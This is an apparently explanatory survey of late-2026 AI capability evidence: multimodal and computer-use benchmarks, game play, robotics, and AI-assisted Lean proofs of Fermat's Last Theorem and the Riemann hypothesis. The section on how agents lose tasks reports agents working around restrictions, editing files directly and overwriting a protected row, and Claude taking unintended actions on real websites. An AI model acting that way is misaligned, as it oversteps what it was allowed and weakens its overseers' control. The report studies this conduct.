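The most informative results of late 2026 come from tests in which the model works as an agent and can manipulate the image. One of these tests, VIALS, has 161 questions about scientific images. Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) describes a run in which each model answered every question three times and got credit only if all three answers were correct. Gemini 4 Carbon solved 103 questions (64 per cent), GPT-6 Astra solved 101, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 61 per cent. These scores are too close to name a winner with any confidence.

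The *Multimodal Knowledge Agent* (MKA) benchmark is closer to office work. Google DeepMind built the benchmark's 200 private tasks from architectural drawings, engineering schematics, clinical scans and similar files. The agent has up to 250 turns to produce a file such as a slide deck, a spreadsheet or a marked-up image, and another model grades the result against about 70 expert-written criteria. According to Artificial Analysis' *Multimodal Knowledge Agent (MKA) benchmark* (2026), Fable 5.2 satisfied 57 per cent of the harder criteria by weight, Gemini 4 Carbon 54 per cent and Opus 5.5 53 per cent.

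Google's own figures for the same 200 tasks are much higher, at 73.3 per cent for Fable 5.2 and 71.9 for Carbon. They are probably higher because they also count the easier criteria. Google's report treats the difference between the models as noise, according to *Claude Fable 5.2 edges Gemini 4 Carbon on Google's benchmark* (Rijo, 2026). By both measures, the models fail to complete much of the work on tasks where the pictures are essential. The best model varies by field. Fable 5.2 led in engineering, for example, and Carbon in healthcare.

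### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam is mostly a text test, although it often appears among multimodal results. Only about 14 per cent of its 2,500 difficult questions, which cover many academic subjects, need an image. A model that answered every text question correctly but no image questions would score about 86 per cent.

When Phan and colleagues (2025) published *Humanity's Last Exam*, the best model scored 8 per cent. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 53.0 per cent with tools in February 2026. Vellum, a software company, lists 65.0 per cent for Fable 5.1 in September, compared with 57.2 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic reported 74.2 per cent for Fable 5.2 in November.

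That is a rise of 66 points in under two years. Image questions can account for at most 14 of those points, so at least 52 came from text-only questions. The first and last scores also aren't directly comparable, because the 8 per cent was scored without tools, while the recent models could use them. The rise is strong evidence of progress in academic knowledge and reasoning, but it is nearly useless as evidence about vision.

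Web search is another difficulty because the questions are public and a model can find answers online. Anthropic uses a blocklist for this test and also checks for cheating afterwards. In February 2026 it improved its detection method, found three more cases and lowered Opus 4.6's score from 53.1 to 53.0 per cent. Three questions are worth only 0.12 points, so these cases barely affect the score. Leaked questions that a model has learned in training are harder to detect. The exam's makers have since released HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 1,000 questions. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports that Gemini 4 Carbon ranked first on it in late October.

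### Right answers without looking

A model can often answer a question about an image without seeing the image, because the question gives the answer away or general knowledge is enough. The MMMU benchmark had this problem. MMMU-Pro tried to remove it by giving the questions without pictures to four language models, ten times each, and discarding any question that at least three of the models usually got right.

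They also increased the number of answer options from four to as many as ten, because guessing inflates scores. If a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest among n options:

expected score = k + (1 − k) / n

MMMU-Pro is a harder version of MMMU, a test of questions about images. It raises the number of answer options from four to ten, which reduces the marks a model can gain by guessing. A model that can answer 60 per cent of the questions and guesses the rest would score about 70 per cent with four options but 64 per cent with ten. MMMU-Pro also puts the question inside the image, so the model has to read it there. GPT-4o, a leading model of 2024, scored 69 per cent on MMMU and 52 per cent on MMMU-Pro.

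In *MIRAGE*, Asadi and colleagues (2026) asked newer models questions about images but left out the images without saying so. The models described images they had not been given, including signs of disease in non-existent medical scans, and still scored high on general and medical benchmarks. Their scores fell markedly when the researchers told them there was no image and asked them to guess. In the most extreme case, a model that never saw an X-ray took first place on a standard test of questions about chest X-rays, so a high rank on that test doesn't show that a model can read X-rays.

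Another way to check whether a model relies on what an image shows is to alter the image so that general knowledge gives the wrong answer. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo and colleagues (2025) made changes such as adding a fourth stripe to the three-stripe Adidas logo and an extra leg to animals. Leading models of the time counted correctly in only 17 per cent of such cases on average. Newer models would probably do better, but many ordinary benchmarks couldn't reveal the problem because their images match general knowledge.

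### What cropping and enlarging can fix

Tools also complicate the scores, because they can make up for a weak encoder. One VIALS question shows a gel, a slab on which proteins separate by weight, and asks for the weight range of a faint spot. The image is only 412 by 409 pixels, which would take up about 215 tokens with the encoder from the page example. GPT-6 Astra made a copy four times as wide and high, looked at it and answered correctly in six turns. The copy contains no new information, but it would take up about 3,440 tokens, so each token would summarise a much smaller part of the original image.

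Claude Sonnet 5.5 took 18 turns on the same gel. It measured the reference bands, drew guide lines and calculated the weight of the spot, which it also got right. Grok 4.7 used 27 turns and looked at images 20 times, but answered with the wrong range. It seems to have measured from the printed label "22" instead of the spot it pointed to.

A score with tools therefore measures the whole agent, which is fair if people will use the model with tools. It shouldn't go in the same column as a score without tools. A few published comparisons are hard to interpret because they don't make clear which kind of score they report.

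### What remains weak

Companies and testers disagree about how well models interpret ordinary photographs. In June 2026 Anthropic called Fable 5 the new state of the art in vision, citing its ability to read exact numbers from scientific figures and rebuild a web app from screenshots. Roboflow, which makes computer-vision tools, disputed this in *Claude Fable 5 for Vision*. It reported that Fable 5 came tenth, with 50 of 67 correct on tasks such as counting objects and finding defects in real-world images.

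With only 67 tasks, chance could move that score by ten points in either direction, so tenth place doesn't mean much. The two results are compatible anyway, because Anthropic's examples are all figures and screens, which have sharp edges and printed labels. A model can be excellent at reading those and still be mediocre at counting bolts in a dim photograph. Understanding AI's *Anthropic has caught up to OpenAI in image understanding* reports that until recently leading models struggled to read an analogue clock.

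Progress on this kind of task has been fast too. GPT-6 Astra averages 83.4 per cent over five vision tasks in Roboflow's later tests, compared with 57.6 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-6 Astra still makes many mistakes. In separate Roboflow tests updated in November, it scored 65.0 per cent on object detection, which means finding the objects in a picture and marking where they are, and ranked fourth of 51 models. It scored 77.8 per cent on reading text in images, which most models do well, and ranked eleventh of 58. According to Google, the things that make real documents difficult include illegible handwriting, nested tables and layouts that don't run in a straight line.

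Models are also inconsistent. On VIALS, Kimi K3.1 Pro and GPT-6 Astra each solved about three-quarters of the questions at least once in three attempts. Astra got all three right on 63 per cent, and Kimi on only 45 per cent, so one correct answer doesn't show that a model can answer that question reliably.

Models' understanding of sound is the hardest to judge, because none of these benchmarks tests it separately and a model can answer many video questions from the words alone. On Video-MME, adding subtitles raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's score from 75 to 81 per cent.

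Perception errors compound over a long task as other errors do, but they can be harder to catch. A misread dimension, unlike a bug in a program, may not trigger an error message.

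## Operating computers, playing games and controlling robots

Operating computers, playing games and controlling robots combine the difficulties of perception and of long sequences of actions, because each action changes what the agent sees next. An agent that misreads a screen usually clicks in the wrong place straight away, whereas a misread dimension on a drawing may go unnoticed for hours.

### Clicking on a picture

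To operate a computer as a person does, an agent starts with a screenshot, which an encoder turns into tokens as it would any other image. The model then chooses an action, such as typing a word or clicking "Save". For a click, it also writes the coordinates, for example 912 pixels from the left edge and 640 from the top. The scaffold moves the pointer there, clicks, waits for the program to respond and takes a new screenshot for the model to check.

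Grounding means turning a description such as "the Save button" into a pair of coordinates, and it used to be models' main weakness. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) cites a finding from OSWorld, the best-known test of computer use, that inaccurate mouse clicks caused 75 per cent of failed examples. Models have improved a lot since then. On ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests only grounding, using small targets in professional software, GPT-6 Astra scores 92.7 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol scores 76.9 per cent, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

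If an agent clicks accurately 92.7 per cent of the time, its chance of making no mistake falls to about one half after nine clicks. Agents now complete tasks that take far more clicks, so they must be correcting most of their misses. This is plausible because the next screenshot usually shows that nothing happened. Ordinary buttons are also bigger than the test's targets, so they are easier to hit.

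Moving screens are harder for models to operate than still ones. Suppose a pop-up drifts across the page at 40 pixels per second and the model takes five seconds to decide. By the time it clicks, the close button is 200 pixels from where the screenshot showed it. The model misses even though it understood the screenshot, because the screenshot is out of date. Many tests can't detect this problem. *One Step, Four Clocks*, a paper of November 2026, points out that running a live application doesn't determine what happens to the task's clock while the agent computes. Its example is MiniWoB++, an early set of browser tasks whose reward shrinks over time by default, though most published results use a version without that penalty.

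### OSWorld and its successor

The original OSWorld has 369 tasks on a Linux desktop with free programs such as LibreOffice and GIMP. About a third involve several applications, for instance downloading a file in one and processing it in another. People completed 72.36 per cent of the tasks, with a median time of 112 seconds, according to figures quoted in *OS-Omni* (2026).

Models have passed the human score. On OSWorld-Verified, a version with repaired tasks, Claude Fable 5 reached 86.0 per cent in August 2026 using only the screen, and the best agent of any kind reached 90.2 per cent. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) reproduces the official results. The human score comes from the unrepaired tasks, so the comparison is slightly unfair to people. Epoch AI found that many of the tasks need little or no use of the graphical interface, so a model can complete them by writing code.

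The successor, *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), is much harder. Its 108 tasks take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, some 48 times as long as in the original. In one task, the agent has to file an expense claim by reading the guidelines, matching receipts in an email account against bank charges, and finding missing employee details in an old report. It also has to react to a new email that arrives halfway through, and should ask the user, played by another model, when the evidence is inconsistent. Two people worked through every task to check that it was solvable. A program checks the final state against about 27 checkpoints per task, and a model assesses the few that need judgement.

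This produces a strict score, which is the share of tasks with every checkpoint satisfied, and a partial score, which is the average credit per task. The two scores are easy to confuse, and companies tend to advertise the partial one.

| Model | Version of the test | Strict | Partial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.0 | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0 | 44.3% | 77.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2.0, with modified tasks and grading | 41.7% | 77.9% |
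| GPT-6 Astra | 2.0, offline tasks only | – | 72.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.1, offline tasks only | – | 79.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2.1, offline tasks only | – | 89.3% |

The first row is the best result in the June 2026 paper. The figures for Opus 5 come from Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0*, those for Fable 5.1 come from Steel.dev, and the last two rows come from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, published in November. Progress has clearly been fast, but changes in the benchmark version make it look faster than it was. GPT-6 Astra gained seven points between the two versions with no change to the model.

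If Opus 5 had an independent 77.7 per cent chance of satisfying each of 27 checkpoints, it would complete about one task in a thousand. It completed 44 per cent of tasks, so the checkpoints it missed must be concentrated in certain tasks. On the tasks it didn't complete, it earned an average of 60 per cent of the credit, compared with 43 per cent for Opus 4.8.

From that we can guess Fable 5.2's missing strict score. If its unfinished tasks also averaged 60 per cent, it completed 73 per cent of all tasks. If they averaged 80 per cent, it completed only 47 per cent. The average for unfinished tasks has been rising, so I think the lower end is more likely than the headline figure alone would suggest.

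GPT-6 Astra took about 40 minutes per task in OpenAI's simulation, well under half the human median. In June, Opus 4.8 cost about $72 per attempt, or $350 per completed task. Simular, which helped build the benchmark, has since reported that its own agent cost $15.70 per attempt and had a strict score of 28 per cent, which works out at $56 per completed task.

### How agents lose the task

In *OSWorld 2.0*, agents mostly carried out individual actions well but lost track of requirements, overlooked information that arrived during the task, or submitted work without checking it. Inaccurate clicks no longer explain most failures, and slow reactions can't be the main problem either, because only six of the 108 tasks had a continuously moving screen.

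In one task, the agent approves purchase orders while colleagues send chat messages that change the budget and the rules. GPT-5.5 edited the spreadsheet's underlying file directly and overwrote a protected row. Claude Opus 4.7 kept the spreadsheet intact but missed one colleague's approval. Overall, GPT-5.5 spent 78 per cent of its actions on code, files and other programmatic methods, while Opus 4.7 divided its actions about equally between those methods and the screen. A "computer use" score therefore partly measures programming ability. According to *GUI vs. CLI*, agents that use the screen have trouble interacting reliably over long workflows, while gaps in the available skills limit agents that use text commands.

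Every model spent less than 7 per cent of its effort on recovering from and repairing mistakes. A missed click is easy to retry, but an early decision based on an outdated message affects everything after it. Agents often kept to such decisions even when later evidence contradicted them.

Agents also tend to keep going when something blocks them. In 216 runs, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 bypassed the visible interface in about a third of tasks. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, mostly by working around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic considered the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. An agent that works around restrictions can still look very reliable on a benchmark that scores only the final result.

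Newer models may misbehave less often. On OpenAI's internal safety test, which uses computer tasks chosen to provoke misbehaviour, GPT-6 Astra had a bad outcome in 2.4 per cent of cases, compared with 22.0 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI designed the test and ran it on its own models, so the size of the improvement is less certain than its direction.

### The gap between screens and software

In 2025 METR estimated time horizons in several fields from published benchmark scores. The horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning, though they were growing at a similar rate. Software horizons were around 100 minutes, so computer-use horizons were roughly one to two and a half minutes. METR considered the estimate very uncertain because OSWorld was the only benchmark of its kind in the comparison.

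METR's curve gives a rough update if we assume that every task in a benchmark takes the median human time and that the slope is 0.81, as it was for GPT-5. The strict scores on OSWorld 2.0 then give a 50 per cent horizon of about 18 minutes for Claude Opus 4.8 and 72 minutes for Claude Opus 5. Opus 4.8's score of 83.5 per cent on the much shorter OSWorld-Verified tasks gives 14 minutes, which is close to the OSWorld 2.0 estimate.

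The time horizon for computer use grew from two minutes in March 2025 to 18 minutes in June 2026, doubling every four to five months. Software horizons grew at least as quickly. Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached 12 hours on METR's tasks in February 2026, 40 times the June figure for computer use, so the gap had hardly narrowed by June.

The gap has probably narrowed since. Fable 5.2's range of 47 to 73 per cent would mean a horizon of 1.4 to 5.5 hours, if the tasks in version 2.1 are about as long. METR's latest horizon for software is about 40 hours, 7 to 29 times as long. All these figures could easily be wrong by a factor of two or more, and OSWorld 2.0's checkpoints may be stricter than METR's tests.

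The time a task takes a person is also a worse guide to its difficulty here. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 completed only 20 to 24 per cent of tasks under 45 minutes, and none of those over 163 minutes. Of the tasks that take people less than half an hour, only 11 per cent were easy for agents. People close a moving pop-up or check an edited video without thinking, so the time they take understates how hard such steps are for a model.

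The number of steps in a task is also a poor measure of how long it takes. On OS-Omni, which covers phones and desktops, people needed 46 steps per task on Android and 89 on macOS, but the Android tasks took them longer.

### Searching the web

Web research involves little of the visual difficulty of other computer tasks, because the agent can read most pages as text. BrowseComp tests this skill with questions whose short answers are hard to find but easy to check. A question may give several clues, none of which identifies the answer alone, and the agent has to search until it finds something that fits them all.

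BrowseComp is close to saturation, with GPT-6 Astra at 91.5 per cent, Claude Opus 5 at 90.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 90.4. Several agents working together do better than one. R&D World (2026) lists 88.0 per cent for a single Claude Mythos 5 agent and 93.3 for a group, a reduction in errors of nearly half. Searching is easy to split up because one agent's dead end doesn't spoil another's search. A high score doesn't show that an agent can write a good research report, which has no single short answer to check.

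### Games without instructions

Games let researchers test long sequences of decisions cheaply, and new or obscure games make it harder for a model to rely on memory. ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, so players have to discover what the actions do and what counts as winning. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes a trial with about 500 members of the public, which set a human baseline for each level. The baseline is the median number of actions among people who completed the level, so it leaves out those who gave up.

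At its maximum effort setting, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with a standard scaffold that let it carry forward only the notes it chose to write. It scored 98.6 per cent with a scaffold that preserved its hidden reasoning between turns and compressed long histories, and 99.9 per cent with that scaffold at a slightly lower effort setting. The maximum-effort run cost $26,000 with the first scaffold and $17,000 with the second. Since the model and the games were the same, limited memory, rather than an inability to solve the puzzles, explains much of the lower score.

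With the better scaffold, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. This contradicts, at least for games like these, ARC Prize's expectation that models would need much more trial and error than people even when they succeeded. However, the games have fixed rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize cautions that they lack the open-endedness of the real world.

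Epoch AI tests whether models improve with practice using Earthborne Rangers, an obscure card game about exploring a wilderness. It chose a game that is almost entirely text so that weak vision wouldn't explain poor results. An experienced person takes two to four hours to play through the part used in the test. In July 2026, models showed no improvement over 30 playthroughs, which would take that person 60 to 120 hours.

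GPT-6 Astra then got a perfect score in more than half of its attempts by exploiting a single overpowered card. Epoch AI has since banned the card, according to *Benjamin Ou*, its page listing that researcher's work. Finding the card was legitimate play, but a test that one trick can beat doesn't measure much learning. Ou's *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* reports that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Fable 5.2 later became the first models to improve substantially over ten playthroughs. That is a notable change in under half a year.

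Models still struggle with the hardest settings of some games. In Slay the Spire, another card game, they win more than 90 per cent of the time at the easiest setting and at most 20 per cent at the hardest (Chen, 2026, *How well can AI play Slay the Spire?*). Dungeons & Dragons requires players to follow detailed rules and coordinate with a team over many turns. In a test led by researchers at UC San Diego, every model became less accurate as the game went on (summarised by PsyPost).

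Agents have also played Minecraft, a game of gathering materials and building, for more than a day. Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026), in *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, gave four agents the single goal of defeating the Ender Dragon. The agents did it in 27 hours and 14 minutes. Hawking (2026), in *Four AI Agents Have Slain Minecraft's Ender Dragon*, reports a token cost of about $520. The agents wrote 2,783 programs and died 605 times, or once every 11 minutes of play per agent.

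Hundreds of deaths only slowed the agents down, because they could repair the damage. Players in Minecraft come back to life after dying, and the agents recovered one another's lost items. They reached the dragon's world after 13 and a half hours and took another 13 to destroy the ten crystals that heal the dragon. The agents had considerable help from an existing library of commands. They controlled their players by writing code for it, which is much easier than watching the screen and pressing keys. The game was also on its Easy setting. Because this was a single successful run, it doesn't show how often the agents would succeed.

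Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Fable 5 had finished Pokémon FireRed using only screenshots, although earlier Claude models had struggled even with extra tools. A blogger, qingze, repeated the run as far as the first badge and read the model's reasoning. In it, the model had written down which city to visit and what to collect 141 turns before the game gave it the relevant item. The full run is good evidence that the model can read a screen and keep going for a long time, but weak evidence that it can find its way through an unfamiliar game, because Pokémon guides are widely available online.

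### From camera image to motor command

A robot has to do everything a screen-using agent does, but its surroundings can change while it is deciding how to act. Many recent robots use a vision-language-action model, which takes in camera images, a written instruction and the current position of the robot's joints, and produces movements. Developers usually start with a model that already understands images and text, then train it on recordings of robots at work. They hope the robot will recognise a mug as a mug even if it has never handled that particular one.

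A model can output robot commands as tokens, just as a language model outputs text. Suppose each command has seven numbers, three for how far to move the hand, three for how far to turn it and one for the gripper. If the model divides each range into 256 levels, a 10-centimetre range gives steps of about 0.4 millimetres, which is precise enough for most household objects. But at one token per number, fifty commands per second would require 350 tokens per second, and a large model can rarely generate them that fast.

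Some designs therefore produce a whole second of movement at once, often as continuous numbers instead of tokens. This makes the movement smoother, but the robot acts for that second on an image taken before the movement began. If someone moves a mug it is reaching for, its hand closes where the mug was, just as a screen-using agent may click where a pop-up was.

Another solution is to pair a slow planning model with a fast controller. The planner might process the scene eight times a second and choose an action, such as grasping a mug by its handle. The controller, a much smaller network, might correct the movement 200 times a second using the latest sensor readings. A hand moving at 50 centimetres per second travels about 6 centimetres between the planner's decisions, but only 2.5 millimetres between the controller's corrections. The controller can correct for a slipping grip, but it can't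 detect that the robot has picked up the wrong mug.

Data is a bigger obstacle than speed. Language models learn from text that people had already written, but robot data usually has to be recorded on purpose, often by someone steering the robot by hand. A hundred full-time operators would record about 200,000 hours in a year, while a person would need over a billion hours to read 30 trillion tokens, a plausible training set for a large language model. Recordings from one robot also transfer imperfectly to another with a different arm or gripper. Simulators can generate practice data much more cheaply, but they model friction, cloth and liquids only approximately.

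General-purpose models are improving quickly at simulated robot tasks. In Anthropic's own test on RoboDojo Sim, a set of such tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 64.9 per cent, compared with 27.6 per cent for Fable 5.1, 39.4 for Opus 5.5 and 29.8 for GPT-6 Astra. The score more than doubled from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2, which suggests that the earlier version lacked a particular skill that the later one has. Simulated scores are a poor guide to success in an unfamiliar kitchen, where the lighting is bad, drawers stick and breakages can't be undone.

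Task length probably matters even more for robots than for software. HORIZON's tests on a simulated two-armed robot suggested this, as performance fell steeply when tasks got longer, although the models had to plan without seeing the results of their actions. A robot that succeeds at each manipulation 95 per cent of the time and can't repair its failures will clear a table of 14 objects only about half the time.

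The best long-run evidence from a physical task comes from driving. METR's 2025 comparison found that the distance Tesla's self-driving software covered between failures had doubled about every 20 months, far more slowly than horizons for software or computer use. This rate may not apply to household robots, because driving differs from handling objects and METR had to use a separate method for it.

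## Scientific and social uses: what is claimed and what has been shown

The best evidence of what AI can do for science comes from mathematics, because a computer can now check a finished proof within hours or days. In most sciences every attempt takes real time, which is also part of why robots improve slowly. Chemists wait for reactions, and doctors wait to see whether patients recover. Claims about medicine, schools and jobs are therefore much harder to assess.

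### What "checked in Lean" means

Lean is a programming language for mathematics. A user writes definitions, a statement and a proof, and a program called the kernel checks that each step of the proof follows from the ones before. Most projects build on Mathlib, a library of definitions and theorems that human experts have reviewed.

In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, explains what to check when someone says a proof has been verified in Lean. The formal statement has to mean what its author intended, the code has to compile, it has to prove that statement and not a similar one, and the proof must not exploit a bug in Lean. The statement itself is easy to get wrong. Buzzard gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks correct but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ =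 0³.

Proof-checking software can also have bugs. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes one, since patched, that made Lean display a very short bogus proof of the theorem as correct. Careful users therefore also run proofs through checkers written by other people in other programming languages.

### The Riemann hypothesis

Bernhard Riemann's hypothesis of 1859 is about how regularly the prime numbers are spread. A standard formula, the logarithmic integral li(x), estimates how many primes there are up to x. The hypothesis is equivalent to a limit on the error of that estimate, for every x from 2,657 upwards:

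|number of primes up to x − li(x)| < √x × ln(x) / 8π

There are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the hypothesis implies that the estimate is off by less than 1.1 million, or 0.003 per cent.

AI went from failing to prove the Riemann hypothesis to proving it in about three months. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude had tried and failed to prove it, but had improved a related result. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* said that the problem was no closer to a solution. By October AI had proved a weaker version, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full hypothesis that he had found with Claude.

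MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge steered the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and that Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The work took months of repeated expert guidance, so it isn't evidence that a model could have found the proof from a single request.

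Alpöge published 17 million lines of Lean and no paper. Within a day, dozens of people had compiled the code. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how they then used two separate tools to confirm that the theorem was exactly Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis, which experts had vetted long before. Several independent checkers accepted the proof. (Claude wrote one of them, but the others include Lean's own kernel and programs from third parties.)

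A human attempt, a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, appeared on the same day but had a very different reception. Readers using AI models reported problems in it within hours, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026).

Alpöge's proof has many critics, who mostly object to its form. His attempt at an English version ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop" (quoted in Romero, 2026, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*). De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof should be something people can share and learn from, and that this one gives them no insight.

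They are right that nobody yet understands why the hypothesis is true, but "empty" is too strong. Mathematicians have spent decades proving theorems that assume the hypothesis or its generalisation, and Alpöge's code covers both. For example, Miller's test, a well-known method for recognising primes, was completely reliable only if the generalised hypothesis was true. Its users can now rely on it, even if nobody has read the proof.

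Human experts may come to understand the full proof, as they did October's proof of the weaker version. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, expects that extracting its ideas will take years. The Clay Mathematics Institute's $1 million prize will also have to wait. According to Huxiu's *Lean与Mathlib联合确认Anthropic数学家Alpöge的黎曼猜想证明通过形式化验证* (2026), the rules require formal publication and at least two years of public scrutiny, which more compute cannot shorten.

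### A result that people checked by hand

Three days after the Riemann announcement, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a new algorithm for minimum spanning trees. Suppose cables can be laid between certain pairs of towns, each at a known price. A minimum spanning tree is the cheapest set of cables that connects all the towns. The new algorithm finds it in time proportional to the number of possible cables, without making random choices. Computer scientists had wanted such an algorithm for decades.

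Aaronson discusses the result in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). The three researchers wrote that GPT-6.2 Astra had generated the main ideas and that their own part was to verify, simplify and clarify them. This attribution is quite credible because researchers normally have reason to claim more credit for themselves.

The new result has almost no practical benefit. A randomized algorithm from the 1990s was already as fast, and the best earlier non-randomized one was slower only by a factor of less than about five on any network anyone could build. Like many of the theorems AI has proved, the result is valuable because it settles an old question.

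### How agents checked Fermat's Last Theorem

The best-documented of these projects began with Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995, in 129 pages. Buzzard leads a project to write a proof in Lean, with funding until 2029. Its present phase assumes several deep results from the 1980s without proving them.

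Anthropic set Claude the same task without those assumptions. The idea came from Tianyi Peng, an Anthropic researcher whose group at Columbia University had designed Prove2Me, a platform for dividing up such work. *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, published by Anthropic, gives a day-by-day account of the run, which started on 7 August 2026 and finished on the night of 17 August. People wrote only one line of Lean, the statement of the theorem, and none of the mathematics. They occasionally told the agents what to prioritize, such as proving a theorem by Barry Mazur early.

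Claude's first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project. DAPLab's *Prove2Me* (2026) adds that they duplicated one another's work. Prove2Me solved this by keeping the state outside the models, in a shared graph of statements. An agent can prove a statement directly, or split it into smaller statements and prove that these imply it. Any other agent can then work on one of the smaller statements. Once they are all proved, the platform marks the larger statement as proved, and this repeats up to the main theorem.

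The agents took the overall route from Wiles. If there were a solution aᵖ + bᵖ = cᵖ for some prime p of at least 5, one could use its numbers to write down a peculiar equation:

y² = x(x − aᵖ)(x + bᵖ)

Wiles proved that equations of this type correspond to modular forms, which are highly symmetric functions. Kenneth Ribet proved that this particular equation would need a modular form that doesn't exist, so no such solution exists. Both steps depend on a large body of theory that Mathlib lacked, and the finished proof uses 29,511 intermediate theorems.

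Lean rejects faulty proofs, but an agent can still spend days trying to prove a false statement without Lean showing that it is false. So other agents usually checked that a statement was true before anyone tried to prove it. On the last day, one reviewer approved a false lemma because it had argued a case instead of calculating it. A second agent did the calculation and found a counterexample before anyone had started on a proof. These agents look much better at acting on contrary evidence than the failing teams Wang and colleagues studied, though Claude chose most of the excerpts Anthropic published.

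The agents were also poor at predicting how long work would take. On the tenth day, one agent took two hours and 16 minutes to finish a step that another had estimated would take weeks.

Prove2Me compiles each proof separately, so a theorem it marked "proved" had not yet been fully checked. The next morning the team recompiled every theorem, and a day later built them all as one project. That build would have failed if the main theorem had depended on any axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones. An outside tool confirmed that the theorem's statement was the intended one, and a separately written checker accepted the whole proof.

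The checker matters a great deal in a task this long. If each of the 29,511 theorems had a 99.9 per cent chance of being right and nobody checked them, the chance of no errors would be about one in seven trillion. Lean rejects faulty proofs, so the agents only have to try again. MAKER's voting did something similar for the Towers of Hanoi, but the researchers supplied the strategy for that task, whereas these agents worked out most of the smaller steps themselves.

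The run used about six billion output tokens, or 200,000 per theorem. At Anthropic's current price for Fable 5.2, the run would cost $240,000, not counting the tokens the agents read.

The proof has 13 million lines, and about two in five of the theorem statements in its files repeat one from another file. It proves the major theorems it relies on only in the special cases it needs, so other mathematicians can't simply reuse them. Moving to a newer version of Lean changed a quarter of the proof files. Buzzard called the work an extraordinary achievement, but in The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* he also says that we learn nothing about mathematics from it, only what formalisation can now do.

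In November Anthropic repeated the exercise with 1,000 agents running an early version of Fable 5.2. Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, reports that the agents finished in 28.7 hours, used a third as many tokens, and produced a proof a seventh as long. They had general-purpose tools instead of Prove2Me, and no researcher directed them.

The second team had a head start, so this isn't clear evidence of a ninefold improvement in under three months. Anthropic gave it 60 statements to prove, including 59 milestones on the way to the theorem, along with definitions and 47 lemmas from the first run. Much of the difficulty in August had been finding a workable way to divide the problem. The second team was also far larger. If "dozens" of agents meant 50, the first run took about 13,000 agent-hours and the second nearly 29,000.

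### The classification of finite simple groups

Formalisation is also revealing mistakes in published mathematics. A group is a collection of symmetries, such as the 24 ways of rotating a cube so that it looks the same, and finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups. The proof that the list of finite simple groups is complete runs to about 15,000 pages by around 100 mathematicians, and few people, if any, have read all of it.

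Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's staff directed dozens of agents for 24 days and produced 43.1 million lines of Lean. People had a larger role than in the Fermat run. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues publish the blueprint they gave the agents at the start and name 31 human contributors.

Most of the errors found were misprints or missing conditions, but 34 were serious enough that the team had to work around them. The worst was in the proof of the Unbalanced Group Theorem. *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (Cook, 2026) explains that the published proof was wrong, although the theorem is true. Human referees had missed the error, so the project contributed to mathematics even though it did not aim to prove anything new.

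Buzzard also raises the subtler concern that the code may not state the intended theorem. Mathlib doesn't yet define most of the 26 exceptional groups on the list, so the statement relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions from an AI-written library. As of November, he had not met anyone who claimed to have checked those definitions carefully. He thinks the proof itself is the best evidence that they are right, since the theorem would probably have been impossible to prove with a wrong list. The Riemann hypothesis doesn't have this problem because its statement was already in Mathlib.

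### When results arrive by the hundred

In October OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers at once, most of them from a single prompt. About 45 per cent came with some Lean code. Buzzard found that for around 38 of the 290 theorems with code, the code doesn't state the paper's main result. One paper claims to prove a conjecture from 1960, for example, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed that the code proves every main result, but a reader who sees "comes with Lean code" could easily assume it does. Three of the papers without code have been retracted because of a sign error.

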